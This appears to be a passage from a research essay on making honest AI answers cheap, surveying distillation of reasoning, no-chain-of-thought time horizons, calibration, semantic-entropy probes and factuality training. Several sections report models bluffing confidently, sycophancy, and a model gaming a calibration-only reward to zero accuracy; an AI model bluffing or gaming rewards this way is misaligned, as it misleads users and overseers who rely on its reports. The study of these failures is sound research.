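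The training of today's reasoning models looks more like expert iteration. A model writes many long attempts at a problem, an automatic check identifies the successful ones, and training makes similar reasoning more likely. The computation spent on long attempts corresponds to search, and the answer key corresponds to the final score in Go. This works well in mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked. Iterated amplification was designed for questions without an answer key, where developers still rely on human or model judges.

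AlphaZero's network trains to predict the outcome of a search without searching, and $X$ trains to answer without subquestions. A reasoning model, however, mostly trains to write better reasoning, which it has to write out again for every new question. Distilling such a model usually passes on the written reasoning along with the answers. Redwood Research observes that developers can now transfer abilities learned through reinforcement learning back into the original base model for a tiny fraction of what the reinforcement learning cost, but an answer that took 10,000 tokens still takes 10,000 after the transfer. Honest reasoning can therefore take less compute only if developers deliberately train the model to skip the written steps, or if it learns on its own to do some of the work inside its layers.

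## How much reasoning language models do without writing it out

A language model produces each token by sending its input once through a fixed stack of layers, called a forward pass. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so the model can do some reasoning within a pass without writing anything. Writing out steps allows more reasoning, because each written token becomes input for the next pass. The first premise of the amortization argument therefore depends on how much of the written reasoning a model can instead do in the passes that produce its answer. In 2024, two research teams deliberately tried to move reasoning into those passes. Later work has measured how much reasoning ordinary training has moved into them without that aim.

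### Training on final answers only

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, took the most direct route. The title uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thought (System 2) and fast, automatic thought (System 1). They compare the aim to a drive to work, which takes planning the first time and hardly any after many repetitions. One model, Llama-2-70B-chat, served as both teacher and student:

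1. The model answers a large set of questions using a slow procedure that writes intermediate text.
2. The team throws away the intermediate text and keeps the final answers.
3. With no answer key to check against, the team keeps only consistent answers. For short answers, it runs the procedure several times and takes the majority answer. For comparisons between two texts, it swaps their order and drops the example if the verdict changes.
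4. The model trains to give the remaining answers directly.

They tried this with four slow procedures. Rephrase and Respond restates the question in more detail before answering it. System 2 Attention first rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or biased material. Branch-Solve-Merge, which they used to grade other models' answers, lists criteria, scores each one separately and combines the scores. The fourth was ordinary chain of thought, tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table gives accuracy or, for grading, agreement with human raters.

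| Procedure and task | Direct answers before | Slow procedure | Direct answers after | Tokens, slow procedure | Tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 | 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 | 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with biased prompts | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 | 56 |
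| Branch-Solve-Merge, grading on familiar data | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 | 4 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, grading on a different benchmark | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 2,063 | 4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 | 18 |

On the last-letter task, the student scored more than twice as high as the procedure it learned from. The consistency filter explains part of this, since accuracy fell to 87.5 percent without it. Practice explains another part. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, raised accuracy from 30 to 69.5 percent without the slow procedure. So not all of the improvement came from learning to do the procedure's reasoning without writing it out.

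The trivia result matters most for honesty because the questions came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Most of the questions included biased information that tends to pull a model toward a wrong answer. Before training, the model needed a separate rewriting step to resist the bias. Afterward it resisted without that step, and it used about a third as many tokens as its direct answers had before training. Accuracy on unbiased questions also rose, from 73.8 to 78.6 percent, although the test had only 50 of them. This is a small case of an honest answer taking no more computation than a dishonest one, and it covers only the kind of bias the model was trained on.

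Distillation clearly failed on math word problems. The model solved about half of them with chain of thought, but its direct answers did not improve after distillation. Yu and colleagues conclude that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. The training data may also have been at fault, since it contained only 7,461 examples and 43 percent of the target answers were wrong.

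### Removing the written steps gradually

A final answer gives a model little guidance about how to reach it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, therefore kept the written steps at the start of training and took them away a few at a time, a method they call stepwise internalization. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. (The digits are in reverse order, which makes the arithmetic easier for the model.) The team then deletes the first token of the working and trains the model to write the rest, and continues until nothing is left between the question and the answer. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of the working, $y$ the answer and $s$ the number of tokens removed so far, training minimizes

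$$\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) = -\log P_\theta\big(y,\, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x\big).$$

This is ordinary chain-of-thought training when $s = 0$, and the model has to answer directly when $s = m$. In the multiplication experiments, $s$ rose by eight tokens with each pass through the training data.

Removing tokens from the end of the working instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the computation for early tokens across all the positions of the question, while late tokens depend on earlier steps and leave the model only a few positions in which to compute them. Training was also unstable, because each removal suddenly changed the task. It helped to reset the optimizer, which keeps running statistics about past updates, and to occasionally remove some tokens ahead of schedule. Even so, of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that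 differed only in their random seed, only one learned the task. In a test on seven-digit numbers, removing sixteen tokens per pass instead of eight stopped the model from learning at all.

When gradually removing the written working during training succeeded, the gain was large. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, got 29 percent of four-digit multiplications right after training on answers alone, and none of the nine-digit ones. With gradual removal, it got 99 percent of the nine-digit problems right and answered 11 times as fast as a version that wrote out 246 tokens of working. That working has far more than 12 steps, so the network must do many of them in parallel. With eleven-digit numbers, it could no longer do all the working internally, but a version that wrote out part of it stayed above 70 percent accuracy and was four times as fast as writing it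 all out.

The results were weaker on the word problems. The last column below shows the share of the benefit from written steps that each model kept after it stopped writing them.

| Model | Writes its steps | Direct, trained on answers only | Direct, after gradual removal | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
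| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Mistral scored 51 percent without written steps, compared with 44 percent for the much larger GPT-4. But the two models that were most accurate with written steps kept less of the benefit than the two weaker ones. The written steps were also very short, with a median length of 24 tokens in the test set. Omitting them saved Mistral about that many tokens per problem and lowered its accuracy by 17 points.

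These results suggest that part of the failure of Yu and colleagues came from the data and could be fixed. Mistral, trained on final answers alone, reached 38 percent on the same benchmark with 378,000 examples. The Llama model was ten times as large but reached 7 percent with 7,461 noisier examples. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways too.

Longer reasoning would take much more training to absorb this way. At eight tokens per pass, removing the 10,000 tokens of the hypothetical honest answer would take 1,250 passes through the training data, while Deng and colleagues stopped their runs after at most 200 passes or 24 hours. If a task is regular enough, the reasoning can instead be moved outside the model. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models turn their reasoning about control tasks into ordinary programs that run without the model.

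### Why answers alone are often not enough

Most digits of a long product depend on digits that lie far apart in the two numbers. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a network trained to reason implicitly had learned the long-range connections this requires, but that the standard way of training language models does not encourage a network to learn them. So for multiplication, suitable weights exist even in a small network, but training on questions and answers may never find them. In such a case, the first premise can hold while the second, that training will compile the honest computation, fails.

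Temporary help can also come from the prompt. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) invented a task in which a string of characters goes through five successive translations, each with its own phrasebook. During training, they put the relevant phrasebook entries in the prompt and randomly left out a growing share of them. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model eventually translated perfectly without any entries in the prompt. It needed about a tenth as many examples as a model trained only on inputs and outputs. For a simplified version of the task, they proved that the number of examples needed without such help grows exponentially with the number of translations.

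Two details limit what this implies for honest reasoning. Before this training began, the model had already been taught to follow phrasebooks silently, using other phrasebooks. It also absorbed only the entries whose absence made its answers worse in training. If a check in a model's honest reasoning never affects the reward, this kind of training does not push the model to absorb it.

It is harder to establish whether a model that has stopped writing its steps still carries them out. *CausalFlip* (2026) compares the internal states of models trained on questions about cause and effect. On one type of question, the states of a model trained to reason implicitly had a similarity of 0.89 to those of a model that writes its reasoning, and only 0.12 to those of a model trained without reasoning. *CausalFlip* takes this as evidence that the implicit model now reasons internally. But the comparison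 uses the last token of the question, before the model that writes its reasoning has written any. The two models may start in similar states without going through the same steps.

Zhu and colleagues have more direct evidence from changing the phrasebooks and checking which layers of the network were affected. Changes to a later phrasebook affected later layers, as expected if the network performs the translations in order. After training, they could trace the knowledge in each phrasebook to a small group of layers.

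Models can also fail partway through reasoning they don't write out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes Llama-2 models that reliably recalled the intermediate fact needed to answer a question but often failed to use it in the next step. For example, a model asked where the author of a novel was born might identify the author correctly but give the wrong town. According to the survey, the main bottleneck is the number of layers.

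### Shorter answers from a reasoning model

In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) collected responses from DeepSeek-R1, which thinks at length before writing a condensed final response. They trained one student model on the full responses, including the thinking, and another on just the condensed ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the first student wrote 8,741 tokens on average and scored 37.6 percent. The second wrote 321 tokens, 27 times fewer, and scored 34.0 percent. Li and colleagues describe the loss as 4.6 percent, although the scores they list are 3.6 points apart.

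That looks like a very good tradeoff, but there are reasons for caution. An answer of 321 tokens has room for a compact explanation, so the student had not moved all of its reasoning into the weights. The absolute scores were also low. The student scored 29.0 percent before any of this training, and blind guessing among four options gives 25 percent. After training on 500,000 full responses, the same student later scored above 48 percent, so the slow reasoning used as the baseline for the small loss was still far from its best.

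The student trained on condensed responses also couldn't reason at length when told to think carefully. It wrote 541 tokens and scored 32.4 percent, no better than before. To preserve the option of reasoning at length, Li and colleagues trained another student on full reasoning only for questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, about 36 percent of the total, and on condensed responses for the rest. This student scored 38.9 percent when it reasoned at length and 34.5 percent when it answered directly. When it decided for itself how long to think, it used 2,033 tokens and scored 35.1 percent, so it wasn't yet very good at choosing when longer reasoning would help.

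### How far current models get without written steps

Most of today's leading models have absorbed some of their reasoning without being trained to do so in these ways. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research and other groups measured how much in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and some safety-related tasks. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept each model from writing any reasoning before its answer.

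The team used two scales of difficulty to compare questions from such different fields. The first is the average time a person takes to solve the question with paper, pencil and a calculator. Some benchmarks included these times, and for others the team ran small trials with people. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times from examples of real human times. The second scale is the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight at each question.

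From these scales they calculated a time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organization METR introduced for software tasks. The success rate usually falls as questions get longer, and the analysis fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The token version puts reasoning tokens in place of minutes.

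GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three human minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days in minutes (95 percent confidence interval 167 to 691) and every 437 days in tokens (interval 341 to 571). If both trends continue, Ward and colleagues expect a horizon of about 25 minutes or 12,000 tokens by 2030. Models could then reach the honest answer in this discussion's 10,000-token example with a direct reply at least half the time. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the longest horizon is probably already higher.

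These figures may understate how much models can learn to do without written reasoning. Reasoning models are rarely trained to answer immediately, and forcing them to do so may make their answers worse. The tests also didn't include the kind of training Deng and colleagues used, which might have helped considerably.

### Memorized answers and extra room to compute

A correct direct answer can also come from memory. A model might recall the answer to a history question that a person would need several minutes to work out, and the question would still lengthen the horizon in minutes. Some of the 43 benchmarks include factual recall, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their headline number is an imperfect measure of reasoning. The token scale offers a partial check, because o3-mini should need few tokens for a fact it can recall. The horizon grows at a similar pace on this scale, so recall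 is unlikely to account for most of the trend.

Memorization can badly distort tests of how well a model solves math problems without writing out its reasoning. On well-known public collections of past competition problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 percent right with no written steps and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, which suggests it had seen the answers. On 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, it got 45 percent right without written steps and did worse on harder problems, as expected if it was working out the answers.

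On the same problems, Opus 4.5 got 51 percent right instead of 45 when the prompt ended with meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This made its horizon about 1.3 times as long. Dots, dummy text and repeating the problem all worked about as well as numbers. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler unless they had special training. The extra tokens probably help by giving every layer more positions to work in, but they add no layers, so they can't lengthen a chain of steps that depend on one another.

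Filler takes computation because the model has to process it on every question. A speed penalty that counts only written tokens would miss this. As with the chess networks, fewer written steps do not always mean less computation. The models of 2026 are much larger than GPT-2, and part of the growth in unwritten reasoning since 2019 must come from doing more computation in each pass.

The choice of benchmarks seems to affect the growth rate only moderately. Doubling times in individual fields ranged from 246 to 387 days, and the overall trend held when the team left out any single model or kept only questions with measured human times.

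### Written reasoning has grown faster

Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days for agents that do software tasks and are allowed to write out their reasoning. They report that the two trends diverged after GPT-4 and that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

More recent estimates give even shorter doubling times for such agents. In January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 on its new set of tasks, compared with 109 days on the old set, and noted that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The table converts each doubling time into growth over one year.

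| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning, human time (Ward and colleagues) | 373 days | 2.0 times |
| No written reasoning, o3-mini tokens (Ward and colleagues) | 437 days | 1.8 times |
| Software agents, the comparison that Ward and colleagues use | 182 days | 4.0 times |
| Software agents since 2024, old tasks (METR) | 109 days | 10 times |
| Software agents since 2024, new tasks (METR) | 89 days | 17 times |
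| Software agents, November 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rows measure different things, so dividing 27 hours by three minutes would be a mistake. The agents can run code, see what went wrong and try again, so their progress reflects better use of tools as well as longer reasoning. Their tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the direct answers cover a much wider mix. The rows also cover different periods. The difference between 373 and 182 days is uncertain, because the interval around the first figure includes the second.

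Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis of software agents while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

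With these reservations, models are probably learning to do more reasoning without writing it out every year, while the reasoning they can do in writing grows faster. For a question of fixed difficulty, an honest answer therefore takes less computation over time and may eventually need no written steps. On hard questions, however, an honest answer has to reflect the model's best computation, which now includes hours of written work. If written reasoning reaches four times as far each year and direct answers reach twice as far, the share of its best work that a model can do without writing halves every year.

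A success rate of one half also falls far short of the first premise, that the fast model gives nearly the same answers as the slow one. How serious this is depends on whether the model fails on the same questions every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 agents, which have a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If direct answers follow the same pattern, a model with a three-minute horizon gets many three-minute questions right every time. It could answer those quickly and honestly, provided it can tell them apart from the ones it always gets wrong.

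## Making honest self-checks cheap: uncertainty and fact-checking

Judging how far to trust an answer may take much less work than finding the right one. In the payroll example, the model can't trace two thousand lines of code in a hundred tokens, but it can say "I have not traced this, and about one program in five like it has a bug," if it has learned the right frequency. Training might be able to compile the self-assessment needed for an honest answer even if it can't compile all of the reasoning needed for a correct one.

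### Correct, sincere and calibrated answers

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and sincere if it matches what the system's own computation supports. Calibration is a property of many answers together. A system is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30 percent of the days forecast to have a 30 percent chance of rain.

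A model can be sincere but wrong when it repeats a misconception it has absorbed, or correct without being sincere when it bluffs and happens to guess the right year. A model that gets 60 percent of questions right and says it is 60 percent sure of every answer is calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model rewarded only for calibration ended up with zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score, which a model can earn by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them.

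A useful self-check therefore has to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect self-check scores 1.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing a research paper of the same title, states that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Its example is a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know," whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be. Judging confidence is therefore harder with partial knowledge than with none, and a model that has absorbed some of its reasoning through training will often have only partial knowledge.

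Ordinary training already makes language models somewhat calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a simple reason. A language model first trains to predict text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If the probabilities of its more likely responses were all somewhat too high, scaling them down would reduce the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after this first stage, although models can lose calibration in later reinforcement learning.

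However, these probabilities are internal to the model. If it gives one answer a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, it will state the less likely one in about four replies out of ten, without mentioning the doubt as an honest reply would.

### Asking the same question ten times

One way to expose the doubt is to ask repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this into a measure of uncertainty about meaning. It targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes names the correct mutant protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

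1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. A formula converts the sizes of the groups into a single number.

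In its simplest version the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\text{number of answers in group } i}{\text{number of answers}},$$

where $x$ is the question. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ if all ten differed in meaning. Counting exact wordings instead would give 2.30 whenever the model phrased every answer differently, even if all ten meant the same thing. The formula doesn't use the true answer, so the result would still be 0.90 if six answers had named the wrong protein and three the right one.

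Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering trivia, biology, web searches and simple math problems. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and showing the model its own sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong scored 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different source than its training questions.

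The method can flag correct answers and miss wrong ones. In one case, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as October 1, 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. More seriously, the method misses errors that the model makes every time. If a model bluffs about the payroll program in the same way ten times, its answers have a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude from the method's scope answers that are consistently wrong because of bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or lies in pursuit of a reward.

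Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. Ten extra samples of the hypothetical 100-token honest reply would raise its total to 1,100 tokens and widen the cost gap from 20 tokens to 1,020, not counting the compute needed to compare the samples' meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41 percent fewer samples on average, but the model still has to answer every question several times.

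### Reading uncertainty from a single pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, amortized the measurement of semantic entropy by training a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict whether it is high or low from a single hidden state. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of a language model produces for each token it processes. To get training labels, they had a model answer each question ten times and computed the semantic entropy. They then labeled each question as high or low, using the threshold that made the scores within each group as similar as possible.

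This detector was built without an answer key. That matters for honesty because a detector trained on a judge's verdicts also learns the judge's mistakes, while this one learns only how much the model's own answers vary.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They also worked, slightly less well, on the hidden state just before the model began its answer, so a system could decide whether to answer before generating any tokens. Some of the highest scores came from a biology set with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the type of question.

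Another test suggests that the probes do respond to uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on such passages.

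On familiar kinds of questions, the entropy probe detected wrong answers about as well as a probe trained directly on whether answers were right. Average differences ranged from 2.8 AUROC points in the entropy probe's favor to 2.0 points against it. On unfamiliar question sets, the entropy probe did better for every model tested, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas a probe for correctness may learn features of one data set, such as a subject the model knows well.

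The probes remained less accurate than sampling, but they added almost no computation to each answer, avoiding the five- to tenfold increase that sampling requires.

### How much accuracy the shortcut loses

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They also built a richer probe, a small student network that reads a hidden state from the end of the question and predicts how the meanings of the model's possible answers are distributed, rather than a single score. It learned from 32 sampled answers to each of 4,000 questions. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting wrong answers on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on open-ended questions from MMLU, which are exam questions that require more reasoning.

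| Method | Samples per question in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Spread of the sampled meanings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student network that predicts the spread | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The semantic entropy probe kept about 85 percent of the sampling method's advantage over chance on trivia and 79 percent on MMLU, a small amortization gap for a 32-fold reduction in samples. On trivia, the student network did slightly better than the sampled spread it had learned to predict. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. When all 32 answers agree, the sampled spread is zero even if they are wrong, but the student may have learned that similar questions usually produce disagreement. On question sets it had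 not trained on, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

Every method did much worse on MMLU than on trivia, including those that used sampling. This weakens support for the amortization argument, which is mainly about questions where the true answer takes long reasoning. Even the best method on MMLU, which scored 0.679, rated a wrong answer as more trustworthy than a right one in about a third of comparisons.

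Some of the earlier results may also depend on how researchers graded the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared a common automatic grader, which counts words shared with a reference answer, with a language-model grader, which agreed much better with human judgments. Under the language-model grader, one simple detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on one model and question set. Semantic entropy did comparatively well, averaging 0.760 and 0.712 for the two models tested, but simple rules based on answer length did about as well as sophisticated detectors. Kossen and colleagues graded their short answers by word overlap, so their exact margins are somewhat uncertain. Phillips and colleagues used a language model as grader and still found a usable signal.

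*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) points out that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer sentences, because it ignores how similar the answers are within and between groups. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines uncertainty about meanings with the probabilities of individual tokens, but reports that false answers are still hard to detect when a model repeats them with confidence.

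### Training on a fact-checker's verdicts

A detector leaves the model's answers as they are. Another approach is to do the expensive checking during training and change what the model writes. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this for short biographies and answers to medical questions. Checking by hand would have been slow, since professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for a single biography, so they automated it:

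1. The model writes several responses to each prompt, ten in the case of biographies.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each response into separate factual claims.
3. A smaller model checks every claim against Wikipedia, and the response's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response.
5. The model trains on these pairs. Afterward it writes answers in the normal way, without any checking.

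The last step uses a method called direct preference optimization. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives response $y$, minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gives it. For a preferred response $y^{+}$ and a rejected response $y^{-}$ to the same prompt, training minimizes

$$\ln\!\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,[\Delta(y^{+}) - \Delta(y^{-})]}\Big),$$

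where $\beta$ sets how strongly the model must stay close to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, relative to the copy, than the rejected one.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version without Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers in the largest group. The table shows the average number of correct and false claims per response for versions of Llama-2-7B, on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data.

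| Model | Biographies, correct | Biographies, false | Medical, correct | Medical, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on scores | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Trained on its confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Chat version, then trained on Wikipedia checks | 19.9 | 4.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

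Training on fact-checks against Wikipedia cut false claims in biographies by more than 60 percent, while the number of correct claims rose. The model was trained on facts about 296 people and tested on 59 others, so it must have learned something more general than those facts, probably to prefer the kinds of claims it tends to get right. This is close to a built-in self-check that the model uses without writing any extra tokens. Human raters also found an improvement in an earlier Llama model, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58 to 85 percent.

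The gains were smaller for the chat version, which had already been trained on human preferences and is closer to what people use. Its false medical claims hardly changed. With the earlier Llama model, the confidence scores reduced false claims in biographies from 12.2 to 2.9, but they also reduced correct ones from 13.8 to 10.6. GPT-4 rated responses from models trained on Wikipedia checks as less conversational in about two thirds to three quarters of cases, and events in some biographies were no longer in their natural order.

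A model can be more accurate by making fewer claims. "Mary Wollstonecraft was a writer" is accurate but nearly useless as a biography. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore separates precision, the share of the response's claims that are true, from recall, the share of relevant true facts that the response includes. If there are 20 relevant facts, the sentence about Wollstonecraft scores 100 percent on precision and 5 percent on recall. The method rewards both and computes them without searching the web during training.

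*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that a model rewarded for accuracy and detail could score well on both by writing true statements that have little to do with the question, so its reward adds a score for relevance. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) gives each question its own list of points that a good answer should cover. Preferred responses may also contain false sentences, which ordinary preference training makes more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore has the model learn only from the correct sentences of preferred responses and the false sentences of rejected ones.

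These corrections have a problem similar to that of the fallible judge. An automatic fact-checker is a judge with access to Wikipedia, and training teaches the model to make claims that the checker scores highly. Where Wikipedia is wrong or has no relevant article, the claim that earns the most reward may not be the one with the best support.

### Why a model with a warning signal may still bluff

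A hidden state can indicate that an answer is doubtful even when the answer sounds certain. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how often models hedge when nobody asks them to. The models hedged in 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, and hedging distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.56. The probes did considerably better, although on other models and questions. When a question left out information needed to answer it and the models answered anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption first in only 5.7 percent of cases.

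Kalai and colleagues blame grading in which only a right answer earns a point, so that any guess with a chance of being right beats "I don't know." Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

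$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 90 percent the penalty is 9 points, so an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right is worth −3 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in training, and produces a family of models, each suited to a different penalty.

The calculation assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer. If the grader approves 95 percent of confident payroll assurances, whether or not they are true, an assurance earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points even under the 9-point penalty, so bluffing is still rewarded. A model that can easily tell when it is uncertain needs less effort to answer honestly, but this closes the cost gap only if the grader rewards admissions of ignorance and catches enough bluffs.

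Models can differ greatly when their answers are graded against a reliable answer key. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent of them, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. Its accuracy was two points lower, but it made about a third as many errors. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, so it was still guessing often. Both are reasoning models, and the comparison doesn't show how much thinking each decision to decline required.

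Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, tried to turn the uncertainty signal directly into a policy. They computed the semantic entropy of Llama-3-8B's answers to 2,000 questions at a time. Where it was high, they trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer," and elsewhere to repeat its usual response. To judge the result, they used a distance from a perfect score,

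$$\mathrm{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{I^2 + (N - C)^2}{2N^2}},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $C$ the number the model answers correctly and $I$ the number it answers incorrectly. A perfect model scores 0. One that answers everything and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.30, while one that always declines scores 0.71.

The improvement over the original model was modest. On familiar question sets, the distance fell from 0.380 to 0.364 for full-sentence answers and from 0.467 to 0.428 for brief ones. On unfamiliar sets, it fell from 0.425 to 0.406 for full-sentence answers and from 0.525 to 0.473 for brief ones. Tjandra and colleagues also report a reduction of up to 30.1 percent, but that figure compares their method with a competing one that had made the model worse. Their own method also made full-sentence answers worse when a weaker model grouped the answers by meaning. They suspect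 that the limited training and small number of examples limited the improvement.

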